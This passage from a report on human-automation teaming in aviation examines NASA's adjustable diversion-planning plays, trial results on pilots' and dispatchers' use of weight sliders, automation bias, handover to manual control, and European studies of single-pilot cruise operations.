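6. Once the operator and the pilot agree on an airport, the operator sends the route to the aircraft and the pilot asks air traffic control to approve it.

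Users tailor a play to the situation with six sliders, for risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, the airline's services at the airport, and medical facilities.

Users had asked for this kind of control. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues showed the planner to two experts while preparing the experiment in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (2016). The experts wanted to weight the factors according to the situation or their own preferences. In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues quote a participant in another early trial who was "not always sure what the tool was prioritizing" and therefore relied more on personal judgement.

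### How the planner judges an airport

The planner grew out of NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, a program for finding landing sites for damaged aircraft. Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues explained in 2009 that the best site depends on how well the aircraft can still manoeuvre, the distance to the site, the weather on the way, the approach path, the runway and the emergency services. They considered the risk to people on the ground as well as to those on board.

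The program builds a network of possible routes to the runways in range and estimates the chance of success along each one. Slides from NASA's Ames Research Center (2011) give the formulas for a route made up of several legs:

$$P_{\text{leg}} = \left(P_{\text{stable}} \times P_{\text{wx}}^{\,S}\right)^{D}, \qquad P_{\text{route}} = \prod P_{\text{leg}}$$

Here $P_{\text{stable}}$ is the chance of success per nautical mile of stable flight, and $P_{\text{wx}}$ is the chance per nautical mile in light weather. $D$ is the length of the leg in miles, and $S$ presumably increases with the severity of the weather. If $P_{\text{stable}}$ is 0.9999 and $P_{\text{wx}}$ is 0.999 (both invented values), a 100-mile leg has a 99% chance of success in clear air ($S = 0$), 90% in light weather ($S = 1$) and 73% when $S = 3$. Because the chances for each leg are multiplied together, one very bad leg gives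 the whole route a low chance of success, however good the others are.

The original planner was for severe emergencies, in which time and safety matter most. According to a slide presentation by Brandt, Russell and colleagues, NASA extended it for the ground station to cover bad weather at the destination, sick passengers and less critical failures. In these cases an airline also cares about fuel and services, so risk became one factor among several. The planner evaluates each factor and combines the results into an overall score, but Brandt and her co-authors do not give the formula. The next example therefore uses a weighted sum as a simplified substitute for the real calculation, to show what weights can and can't do.

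### How new weights reverse a ranking

In Brandt and colleagues' example, the operator calls the Medical Emergency play, which gives extra weight to arrival time and the distance from the airport to medical care. The planner recommends Cheyenne, where a trauma centre is 3 nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is farther from the airport.

Suppose the planner scores each airport from 0 to 1 on arrival time ($t$) and medical care ($m$), ignores everything else, and adds the two scores with weights that sum to 1:

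$$V = w\,t + (1-w)\,m$$

Let Cheyenne score 0.5 for arrival time and 0.9 for medical care, and let Denver score 0.8 and 0.5. These scores are invented.

| Weight on arrival time ($w$) | Cheyenne | Denver | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.59 | Cheyenne |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | Cheyenne |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.71 | Denver |

The ranking reverses when $w$ passes 0.57. If the play starts with equal weights, moving the slider slightly is enough to reverse it. An operator who learns that the passenger has stopped breathing could therefore move one slider to rank Denver first, without a separate play for that condition.

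The weights set an exchange rate between the scores. Suppose 0.1 on the arrival-time score stands for 3 minutes of flying and 0.1 on the medical score stands for 1 mile by ambulance. With equal weights, the planner will add up to 3 minutes in the air to save a mile on the road. Many dispatchers would think that a poor trade, since an ambulance usually covers a mile in less than 3 minutes. With $w$ at 0.7, the same 3 minutes would have to save at least 2.3 miles. A slider that runs from "min" to "max" does not show these rates, so an operator may sense that a recommendation is wrong without seeing why. Battiste and colleagues report that pilots who later used the sliders in a cockpit asked for better labels on them.

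### What no weight can express

Now suppose the passenger has severe burns, and the only burns unit in the region is near a third airport. This airport scores 0.4 for arrival time and 0.8 for medical care, because the planner measures the distance to a trauma centre and has no information about burns units. Cheyenne is 0.1 better on both factors, so its lead is

$$w \times 0.1 + (1-w) \times 0.1 = 0.1$$

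whatever the weight. The operator can move the slider from one end to the other and the third airport will never overtake Cheyenne. The same is true of any scoring rule in which a better value on one factor never lowers the total. The real planner very probably works that way, even if it doesn't use a weighted sum.

A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise even when the model contains all the relevant factors. A patient might need a score of at least 0.6 on both factors, and a fourth airport might score 0.65 on each. Cheyenne is too far away and Denver's care is too far from the runway, so only the fourth airport meets both minimums. The operator can't set those minimums with weights, which only express preferences. The fourth airport totals 0.65 at every slider setting, but either Cheyenne or Denver always totals at least 0.67, so the fourth airport never ranks first.

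A filter handles requirements better. In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (2025), Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz of the German Aerospace Centre describe a tool that ranks airports by five equally weighted factors: stopping margin, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind and the forecast of storm clouds. Pilots could also exclude airports that failed a condition, such as a crosswind limit. Such a filter would leave only the fourth airport in the invented example. It wouldn't help the passenger with burns, because a filter, too, can only use facts that are in the model.

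In an online study of the German tool, 13 of 14 pilots found that its filter for airports suited to their airline did not cover what they needed. They proposed adding maintenance, medical care, ground handling for their type of aircraft, and a second independent runway in case one closed. Missing factors are therefore a practical problem, at least in a prototype. The pilots identified these omissions in a calm meeting, while considering faults that allowed plenty of time, and doing so during a fire would be harder.

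Operators at the NASA station could work around the weights by requesting the planner's assessment of an airport it had not recommended and viewing a route there. An operator who knew about the burns unit could still choose the third airport with the software's help, but would have to think of that airport first, because nothing on the screen would suggest it.

### Goals and steps that the sliders leave fixed

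Moving a slider changes where the planner suggests landing but not whether the flight should divert. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge in their presentation that airlines hate diversions and that the station needed tools to help avoid them. The plays also lacked branches, so the steps in a checklist stayed the same when the situation changed. Some participants did not always understand what a play was meant to achieve, which would make it hard to judge whether it fitted the situation.

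The division of work was also fairly rigid, and some events call for a different one. Shively and colleagues worked through three scenarios on paper to see whether one arrangement of roles would suit them all. It suited a fuel leak and a thunderstorm, because in both cases the pilot and the dispatcher cooperated and gave instructions to the software. It did not suit the third scenario, in which the pilot of a flight approaching Washington turned towards the White House. There the software had to warn the pilot, then lock the controls and correct the course. If a play was designed for the pilot to supervise the software, changing its weights could not let the software overrule the pilot.

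Fuller tailoring would let operators change the steps and roles too. That would cover more events but take more skill and time, and an operator who rewrites most of a play is close to planning by hand.

### The ground-station trial

Four dispatchers and two airline pilots tested the station. The dispatchers had a median of 11 years' experience, and each pilot had flown more than 10,000 hours. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked through two 50-minute scenarios, following about 30 aircraft and making about six diversions in each. In one scenario, they had the table of factors, the sliders and the electronic checklist, which NASA calls human-autonomy teaming features. In the other, they had a paper checklist and saw the recommended airports without the factors or weights.

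Participants called plays in both scenarios, so the trial tested whether explaining a play and making it adjustable helps. It can't show whether people do better with plays than without them.

All six participants preferred the station with the teaming features, giving an average rating of 8.5 on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer without) to 9 (strongly prefer with). They were also more confident that they had chosen suitable airports, averaging 7.8 out of 9 with the features and 6.3 without them. They found the planner's recommendations somewhat more acceptable with the features, but with only six people that difference could easily be due to chance.

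Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, analysed what the participants did in the same trial. Workload ratings during the scenario were lower with the teaming features, but each change of flight plan took longer:

| Average per change of flight plan | With teaming features | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 101 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Time looking at the planner | 54 seconds | 28 seconds |
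| Time looking at the traffic map | 38 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Time looking at other displays | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |

Much of the extra time probably went into reading the table, since participants still looked at the planner for 42 seconds when they left the sliders alone. This reading could be useful, because an operator who reads the reasons for a recommendation has a better chance of spotting a bad one.

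The drop in time on other displays is less welcome, because an operator could find evidence there that the planner had missed. Those displays held the flight instruments, airport charts and a wider weather map, and their share of viewing time fell from 21% to 9%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the better table may have made some of the searching unnecessary. But if the table leaves out an important factor, people who study it more closely and look elsewhere less may become more confident in a poor choice. Strybel and colleagues asked whether the additional time led to better diversions, but the trial did not show whether it did.

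### What operators did with the sliders

The slider records are the best evidence on tailoring itself:

| Event | Participants who changed the weights | Factors they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in a lavatory | 5 of 6 | Distance |
| Bad weather at the destination | 2 of 6 | Distance, arrival time |
| Fire in a wheel well | 1 of 6 | Arrival time |
| Medical emergency | 1 of 6 | Distance, arrival time |

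For the lavatory fire, five people independently decided that the preset weight on distance was wrong, presumably because they wanted to land sooner. This suggests that experienced operators can recognise an unsuitable setting and know which slider to move, but also that the designers should change the preset. If nearly everyone makes the same correction, leaving it to the operator takes up time during a fire, and anyone who doesn't make it is left with an unsuitable setting.

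Operators adjusted only the weights for distance and arrival time, never those for risk, fuel, services or medical facilities. Adjustments to distance and arrival time usually serve the same purpose, to get the aircraft on the ground quickly, so a single control labelled "how urgent is this?" might have achieved most of what the six sliders did in these events. It would also avoid a problem with separate sliders. Because distance, arrival time and fuel tend to rise and fall together, an operator who sets all six sliders to the same level could unintentionally give nearness about half of the total weight.

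### The same tools in the cockpit

NASA next put the planner, plays and alerts on a tablet in a cockpit simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew three scenarios with the teaming features and three without, and each set included an easy, a moderate and a difficult event. Battiste and colleagues report that the pilots significantly preferred flying with the features, but that their ratings of situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on), workload and trust did not differ with and without them.

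The lower workload seen with the ground station therefore did not reappear. The jobs were different, since a dispatcher with 30 flights has more monitoring to hand over than a pilot with one. The ground-station result also came from only six people, so it may have been partly due to chance.

Five of the 12 pilots never moved the sliders. Three pilots changed the weights in the easy events, six in the moderate ones and four in the difficult ones. Fewer pilots made changes in the difficult events than in the moderate ones, even though the stakes were higher, perhaps because they had less time.

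The pilots also followed the planner's advice less often in difficult events, such as a medical emergency or a wheel-well fire. With the teaming features, four of the 12 took the top recommendation in these cases and another four rejected every airport on the list. Without the features, six took the top recommendation and three rejected every airport. A play whose name matched the event may therefore have produced a list that a third of its users considered unsuitable. Nobody established whether those pilots were right, so either the sliders failed to produce an acceptable option or the table failed to show why an option was good.

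Alvarez (2020) examined how the severity of an event affects pilots' workload and situation awareness when they divert with an automated planner. In *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies*, Tokadlı and Dorneich review work on human-autonomy teaming and cite this study to support the point that training may have to be longer. In NASA's cockpit trial, severity affected workload more than the interface did. Average workload scores were about 46 in the difficult events and 33 in the others, and the teaming features had no measurable effect.

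A 2021 trial by Tokadlı and colleagues gave pilots more to delegate. Twenty pilots flew a simulator with a Playbook interface, which let them call and modify plays together with an automated co-pilot. They liked the interface for this and used it to follow what the co-pilot was doing and why. They were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible, and found that they became supervisors. They still said they would rather fly with a human co-pilot, and wanted the software to take part in decisions more as a person would.

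### Every event had a play

Every event in NASA's trials had a suitable play. Brandt and colleagues wrote the 13 plays for events in their script, and the operator's job was to select "the appropriate play". The cockpit tablet also offered a play for each emergency the pilots met. In the Playbook evaluation, the findings of Tokadlı and her co-authors concern how pilots and software share work rather than missing plays.

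These trials therefore mainly measure acceptance in the cases the tools were designed for. They are good evidence that pilots and dispatchers like to see a planner's reasons and have some control over its priorities, which matters because an airline will get little from a tool its staff refuse to use. However, people can like an adjustable play just as much when they adjust it badly, and the helicopter pilots' favourite display misled them.

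A stronger test would include events for which the preset weights select a poor airport. The operator could fix some of these selections with a slider, while others would require a factor the planner lacks. Researchers would then compare the airports chosen with those chosen by people who had no sliders. The lavatory fire came closest to an event a slider could fix, apparently by accident, but nobody reported whether the new weights led to a better airport.

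### Noticing that something needs adjusting

An operator has to notice a problem before adjusting a play to it. A NASA simulation of wildfire drones shows how easily people fail to notice. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* (2024), Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four drones mapping a fire. The pilots could call three plays, which sent drones back to base, landed them immediately, or gave one drone's remaining route to another. They could preview and modify each play before starting it.

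In half the runs, an assistant reported changes in risk and recommended a play when the risk became moderate. In the other half, the pilots had the same plays but had to spot the problem themselves.

| Event | Pilots who called a play without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One drone's battery drains unusually fast | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Visibility falls for all four drones | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

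Without the assistant, eight pilots did nothing about the battery, most of whom had not noticed the problem. All eight acted when they had the assistant. If the assistant made no difference, the probability that all eight would change in the same direction would be $2 \times 0.5^8$, or about 0.008 (counting both directions). The result is convincing despite the small sample. However, Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant difference in the pilots' ratings of workload, situation awareness or trust after each run.

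Those ratings raise doubts about how other trials measured awareness. The pilots' average score for situation awareness was 27.3 with the assistant and 27.4 without it, even though eight out of ten missed a failing battery when they didn't have the assistant. People can't report missing something they never found out about. Awareness in the cockpit trial could likewise have differed in either direction despite the equal ratings.

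The assistant helped pilots notice a problem only if the event was in its script. Its designers had decided which risks it would report and which play it would recommend for each, and they left combinations of risks, such as poor visibility with a draining battery, for later work. Nine of the ten pilots followed its recommendations in both events, and the other acted before the recommendation arrived. Following the recommendations was right because they were sound. The trial does not show what the pilots would have done if the assistant had given a poor recommendation, or if it had given no alert during a problem outside its script.

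A reassuring display can also make people search less for alternatives. In the experiment by Sadler and colleagues, 12 airline pilots used NASA's planner to divert six aircraft in each of six scenarios. When the planner recommended a low-risk airport without displaying the risk, pilots looked into other airports 74% of the time. When it displayed the risk, they did so 37% or 38% of the time. When it recommended a high-risk airport, they did so about three-quarters of the time, whether or not it displayed the risk.

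This is an efficient way to use limited attention if the estimate is right. The estimates in the experiment were always right, at least by the planner's own calculations, so the pilots lost nothing by searching less. The danger with a brittle planner is that it will give a low estimate that leaves out an important risk. The pilots' behavior suggests that they would be least likely to look for an alternative in that case.

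Operators may also think a plan doesn't fit the situation when it does. The cockpit tablet's map did not show storms, so pilots sometimes wondered why a recommended route avoided air that looked clear. A pilot who changed the route for that reason would make it worse. Showing the evidence behind a recommendation can therefore help operators avoid bad adjustments as well as make good ones.

### Finding the right setting in time

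Once operators have noticed a problem, they still need to know whether a setting can fix it. An operator who thinks the recommended airport's runway is uncomfortably short might get a better recommendation by raising the weight on risk. But if the objection is that the airport's only fire engine is out of service, and the planner has no such information, changing the weights wastes time and could even lead to a worse airport if the weights were already right. Operators therefore need to know what each factor includes, which takes training as well as a good display. One pilot in Sadler and colleagues' experiment suggested a better way for the planner to make decisions, without realising that it already worked that way.

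The extra time that tailoring takes matters more when more aircraft need help. The 37-second difference in the ground-station trial hardly matters when one flight has a sick passenger and an hour's fuel. But if an airport closes and one operator has to divert ten flights, one after another, the last crew gets its new route after about 17 minutes at 101 seconds per flight, compared with 11 minutes at 64 seconds. In 17 minutes an aircraft at 450 knots covers about 127 nautical miles, and by then some of the airports on its list may be behind it or full of other diverted flights.

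Operators would probably respond by accepting more recommendations unchanged. That may be the best policy for most of the ten flights, but operators would then adjust them least when many flights compete for the same runways and hospitals, and a planner that assesses each flight separately could send too many to one airport. Software could take over some of the work. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station* (Ho, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent for the same type of station that can find diversion airports and send new routes to aircraft by itself when this is "safe and appropriate". The operator would then have more time for the unusual flights, if the agent can identify them.

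## Returning to manual control

When no setting makes a play fit the situation, the operator can drop it and do the task by hand. Designers usually rely on this manual fallback for events they did not foresee. The operator has to notice that the aid no longer fits, understand what is happening, take over the work and make a new plan.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Noticing | No alert sounds, and the operator isn't looking at the evidence |
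| Understanding | The operator knows that something is wrong but not what the software was doing |
| Taking over | Two people each think the other is in control, the controls are slow to use, or the operator is out of practice |
| Making a new plan | The operator chooses hastily or waits too long for help |

To return to manual control, operators must notice the problem, work out what is happening, take over and choose a new plan. They mostly have to complete these steps in order, so the times add up. An aircraft flying at 450 knots towards a storm 100 nautical miles away will reach it in about 13 minutes. If the crew need two minutes to work out what is happening, one to take over and five to choose a new route, they must notice the problem within about five minutes. An alarm would help them notice sooner, but it wouldn't shorten the other steps.

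Battiste and colleagues distinguish conditions that engineers know their system can't handle from conditions they never foresaw. In the known cases, the system may visibly stop working, as the autopilot did when it shut off on Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The crew then know that they have to fly, though not necessarily why. In the unforeseen cases, the software may keep running normally. The route-finder that sent pilots between two Texas storms gave no warning because its calculations had detected no problem.

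### Noticing a problem without an alert

People sometimes miss events just because monitoring is dull, so a miss doesn't prove that an aid caused it. In *Automation*, a report on NASA-funded work with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka describes an experiment that separated the two explanations by giving people the same events with and without an aid.

Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. They were told that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

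| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" follows by subtraction from the group's total. For the unannounced events, any response counted, even a wrong one.)

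Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. The abstract of *Automation* implies 35% instead of 41%, but the gap is very large either way. The dullness of the task can't explain the gap, because both groups had the same gauges to watch. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

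Even so, the aid improved the total score. It added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled well and subtracted about 0.52 for each event it mishandled. At those rates, an aid raises the score as long as it mishandles fewer than about 20% of events. If an error on a mishandled event did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit would fall to about 2.4%. Both limits assume that people watch equally closely however often the aid fails, but they would probably pay more attention to an aid that failed often.

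The students depended too much on the aid and missed events, even though they trusted it less than its reliability justified. On average, they believed it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is what people do. The two are often only weakly related, so an airline can't use a survey about trust to find out whether its dispatchers would notice a bad route.

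The experiment also gives little evidence that an aid frees attention for other tasks. Students with the aid followed the moving target no better than those without it, and found the work just as difficult. Airline staff have more training and more at stake than students, which might make them more careful, but a slowly closing gap between storms is much harder to recognise than a needle in a red zone.

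### Understanding what the software was doing

An operator who notices a problem may still not know enough to fix it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task that an expert system partly or fully automated. When the expert system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide. Their grasp depended heavily on how much control they had kept before the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought it was most likely poorer because people had switched from working on the problem to passively watching the software do so.

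This suggests that the consequences of a failure depend on how much the software was doing before it failed. Wickens describes the degree of automation by the stage of work the software assists with, from filtering information through diagnosis and decision to action, and by how forcefully it assists at that stage. A planner that proposes a single route is more forceful than one that lists several, and a system that changes the route unless the pilot vetoes it is more forceful still.

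Onnasch, Wickens and others found in a meta-analysis that as the degree of automation rose, people performed better while the automation worked and worse when it failed, and they were less aware of the situation. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. People look less at the process they are supposed to be supervising, and when the automation fails they may intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

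Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off in complex work settings. Wickens and other defenders of the effect replied that the work had not properly tested it. The disagreement matters for aviation because flight planning is also complex work. Skilled operators with good displays may keep track of a process even when software does most of it. If so, results from simple laboratory tasks would exaggerate the danger. But an experiment can miss the effect if the degrees of automation hardly differ in practice, or if the failure leaves the operator little to do.

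Skitka's experiment doesn't settle whether more automation makes people worse at handling failures, because it compared an aid with no aid and used simple tasks. A convincing test would have experienced people do realistic work with clearly different degrees of automation, and would include a failure that more automation makes harder to understand. It is reasonable to expect people to perform somewhat worse when automation fails, but not to assume that each extra degree of automation will make every pilot or dispatcher worse at handling failures.

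Automating less can reduce the harm from automation failures, but it also gives up some of the benefit. Another approach is to show people how the automation works, how confident it is, or what data it uses. Wickens reports that this transparency reduced the harm in 12 of 15 studies and increased it in none.

That is encouraging, but a confidence figure that leaves out an important fact could discourage people from checking, as a low risk estimate from NASA's diversion planner might. Raw data are safer if they include the missing fact and the dispatcher has time to look. Wickens also recommends letting people experience a failure in training before they meet one at work.

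### Taking over when two people share the work

Work can get lost when one person hands it to another. Battiste and colleagues summarise NASA's early experiments on flying airliners with fewer pilots, in which ten two-pilot crews handled diversions both side by side and from separate stations. Pilots who sit together can see each other reach for a control. When the pilots were apart, they were less sure who was flying, who was entering an altitude and whether the other had finished a task.

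NASA then added indicators showing who was responsible for what, and tested them with 18 crews. The crews talked more and shared more useful information when they had them. The first officer sometimes worked from a ground station and also had the simple job of rerouting other aircraft around storms. When the captain asked for help, the first officer concentrated on that flight and stopped rerouting the others.

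Battiste and colleagues concluded that anyone who helps a troubled flight should first hand over their other flights, as airline dispatchers often do already. But a ground operator can replace a second pilot cheaply only by looking after many flights most of the time, so the airline needs a plan for when one flight takes up all of the operator's attention.

In a third experiment, 35 airline pilots tried two ways of providing this help. In one, the person who had been following the troubled flight stayed with it and handed over their other flights. In the other, a specialist who had not seen the flight or the weather before took over the troubled flight after a brief message. The researchers found no difference in performance. They inferred that people could catch up quickly using the tools provided, and that airlines could decide based on cost whether to pay a few pilots to stand by or give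 all their flight followers more training.

This result seems to conflict with the idea that people who have been out of touch with events perform badly, but the experiment tested only part of manual fallback. The ground operators learned that a flight needed help, so they didn't have to notice the problem themselves. A pilot working with the researchers played the pilot on board, so the ground operator wasn't taking over an empty cockpit. The experiment was also small. If the researchers compared two groups of 17 or 18, a difference had to be nearly one standard deviation for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and they could easily have missed a moderate advantage for people who already knew the flight.

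### Staffing for the bad days

Suppose 20 ground operators follow 600 flights, or 30 each, and an average of 0.6 flights need one-to-one help at any moment. If the problems are independent, three specialists on standby will be enough about 99.7% of the time. Without specialists, an operator who stays with a troubled flight passes the other 29 flights to the 19 remaining operators, who each take on one or two more. Both arrangements work well on an ordinary day.

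Suppose a storm closes a large airport and ten flights, each followed by a different operator, need help at the same time. Three specialists can take only three of them. Without specialists, the ten operators keep the flights that need help and hand over their other 290, so their ten remaining colleagues have to follow 59 each.

These numbers are invented, but the problem is real because weather affects many flights at once. An airline that staffed for the average day would be short-staffed during large storms, when its planning software is also more likely to face cases it wasn't designed for. An airline can therefore use the NASA result to compare the costs of the two arrangements only if it includes the cost of covering its worst days. The result doesn't show how many flights one person can safely follow.

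### One pilot awake over the ocean

European researchers have studied the handover from a pilot who is awake to one who has been resting. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. EASA, the European regulator, calls this extended minimum-crew operations. It wanted these flights to be at least as safe as current ones, with help from an advanced cockpit and additional decision aids.

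Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe tests with nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. In each of two scenarios, the co-pilot flew alone while the captain waited outside. The co-pilot could press a button to call the captain, who returned after a few minutes. The captain was not allowed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to simulate recovery from sleep.

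In one scenario a passenger fell ill, lost consciousness, recovered and then had a heart attack. Four co-pilots called the captain after the first or second report from the cabin. The other five waited until the heart attack, when a diversion was unavoidable. Those who called early tended to have less work to do alone.

The problem was easy to notice here because the cabin crew reported it, but it was hard to decide whether it was serious enough to wake someone. Several pilots said that in real life they would feel pressure not to wake a captain without good reason. That pressure would grow if airlines used the extra rest to schedule longer flights, because waking the captain might then mean that the crew could not legally reach the destination. This would encourage pilots to delay waking the captain.

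In the other scenario, two hydraulic systems failed between Scotland and Iceland. The aircraft signalled the first failure, and all nine co-pilots called the captain within a few minutes. But the work was much harder. The co-pilots' median rating for mental demand while alone was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario. One co-pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this triggered another warning.

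Even this fallback was easier than full manual flight, because the autopilot remained available and the warning system identified the faults clearly. Pilots said the hydraulic scenario would have been far harder in an older Airbus with less automation. The crews therefore performed well on the checklists partly because some automation was still working.

### Choosing an airport alone

According to the report's summary, the co-pilot started a diversion before the captain was back on duty in eight of the 18 runs, and crews later changed four of those eight choices. The sections on each scenario include only diversions that began before the captain returned to the cockpit, which lowers the count to six, with two changed.

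One of the changed choices was clearly bad, though the others may not have been. During the medical emergency, a co-pilot headed for Lisbon, overlooking that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The crew noticed the mistake when they reviewed the decision together, and they went to Faro instead. The change added only a few minutes, but discovering the closure during the approach would have given the crew much more to do.

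Waiting for the captain also had drawbacks. After the hydraulic failures, one co-pilot kept flying towards Iceland, away from airports in Britain, until the captain was allowed to take part, although the display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. One co-pilot said in the debriefing that "waiting for 15 minutes is a long time", and thought that diverting should not be the co-pilot's decision.

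Five of the nine captains acted before the 15 minutes were up in the medical scenario, and six did so in the hydraulic one, for example by calculating landing distances. The captains had been awake throughout, in a briefing room or coffee bar, so their help was probably useful. A captain who had been asleep might have felt equally ready and made mistakes. The 15-minute rule protects against that, but it is hard to follow in an emergency and leaves the co-pilot alone for longer.

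A second pilot didn't solve every problem. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, although the failures had not affected it. The omission ruled out the nearby airports and, according to the researchers, added about an hour of flying. Some crews may have wanted the extra safety margin, and the debriefings did not establish whether they had forgotten to include reverse thrust.

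The captain's judgement may not be independent either. Rutten and colleagues warn that hearing the co-pilot's diagnosis first may bias the captain, much as an early computer suggestion influenced the pilots in the Flight Planning Testbed. The captain could look at the aircraft's status pages first, but they don't show what the co-pilot has tried or why. A sensible compromise would be to form a quick view from the displays and then ask for the co-pilot's account.

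Returning captains rated their situational awareness higher than the co-pilots rated their own. The captains may have caught up quickly, but such ratings may not show what people missed, as in NASA's wildfire-drone trial. The tests can identify ways a handover goes wrong, but nine crews are too few to measure how often that would happen.

Several pilots wanted software that would recommend an airport as a second opinion. A tool with current closures in its data could have caught the Lisbon error. But a lone pilot would have nobody to question a bad recommendation, so some mistakes would become harder to catch.

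### Why the European study did not support the change

In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combined these tests with surveys, earlier research and a second simulator experiment. They concluded that nobody could currently show that one-pilot cruise was as safe as flying with two pilots. Their main concerns closely match the steps of manual fallback.

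The pilot who has to notice a problem may be drowsy. In the second experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. If the lone pilot becomes ill, something else has to detect it. In an older simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation.

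The other pilot, if just woken, may not be ready to understand the situation or take over. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and an aircraft at 450 knots covers about 260 nautical miles in that time. Some emergencies allow far less time. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask within about 15 to 30 seconds, which is how long a person stays conscious enough to act.

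The evidence on grogginess is mixed. In the second simulator experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well when the resting pilot had been awake for less than three minutes, but they reported difficulty working as a team again. The experiment had few participants and tested a well-practised emergency, so it provides some reassurance about that kind of emergency but little about unfamiliar ones.

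A pilot who is alone has nobody to check their plan. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no substitute that covered all of them. Manufacturers had not given them details of several proposed systems, so they couldn't judge how well those would work. They therefore concluded that one-pilot cruise has not been proven safe enough, but they did not show that it would cause more accidents. Since two-pilot flying is already very safe, it is reasonable to expect those proposing the change to provide that proof.

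### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, EASA had already moved the target date for its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study ended, EASA announced that its rulemaking would focus on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if experience on those flights shows that the technology improves safety.

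This order lets regulators find out how often the technology fails before they remove the second pilot. They will learn less about how a lone pilot would respond to the failures, because two pilots can divide the work and correct each other. Regulators would still need simulator tests with pilots who have actually been asleep.

EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists 12 new rulemaking tasks, none of them about smaller crews. One would require alerting systems on large aircraft already in service to meet current certification standards as far as possible. This should help crews notice faults, but only those the aircraft can detect. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was also moving towards separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation.

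## Keeping the person involved in making the plan

Taking over from an aid is hardest for someone who has only been watching it. Another remedy is to keep the person planning from the start, so that they have less to catch up on if the aid fails and are more likely to notice the failure. Four designs attempt this, and they differ mainly in what the person has to do before seeing a computer's answer.

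| Design | What the person does first | What the computer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning alone with computed feedback | Makes the whole plan | Fuel, times and similar figures for that plan |
| Choosing among several computed options | Possibly nothing | Two or more finished plans to compare |
| Planning first and then receiving a critique | Makes the whole plan | Comments on its weaknesses |
| Getting help with each step | Gathers facts and compares options, with help | Selected or highlighted facts, and perhaps a recommendation at the end |

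### Planning alone with computed feedback

The sketching version of the Flight Planning Testbed worked this way. It led pilots to think about forecast errors, but some of them wasted fuel, and one chose the poor route through the Texas storms unaided.

That pilot was planning a leg near the start of the flight using the one-hour forecast, which showed storm cells just south of Pueblo, Colorado. The current weather map showed none there. Layton and colleagues think the forecast cells probably helped turn him away from the west. The computer's feedback could not correct this, because the computer calculates fuel as accurately for a badly chosen route as for a good one.

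Other pilots made the same mistake with the two maps, apparently without realising which one they were looking at. Several didn't know how to read wind strength or direction from a wind chart. Layton and colleagues therefore recommend making it very obvious which weather is on the screen, and choosing carefully what to display instead of adding every source that might be useful. They also reject the rule that designers should avoid automation to keep people involved, since people make errors too. Designers have to weigh the errors users will make against their own.

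Software could reduce the first kind of error by giving pilots better feedback on the routes they draw, without proposing a route itself. It could show where a route passes closest to a storm, and what would happen if the storm turned out to be 15 or 30 miles nearer. This display would draw attention to weak points whether or not the pilot zoomed in, but only those the designers had thought to measure.

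### Choosing among several computed routes

Layton and colleagues wanted to keep the computer's ability to search through thousands of routes. They proposed that it find the best route of each class, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it, and let the pilot compare them. They also proposed a map on which the pilot could set a limit and the computer would hide or dim every stretch of airway that exceeded it. They also suggested a warning when a route came too close to a developing storm, or software that would not display such a route at all.

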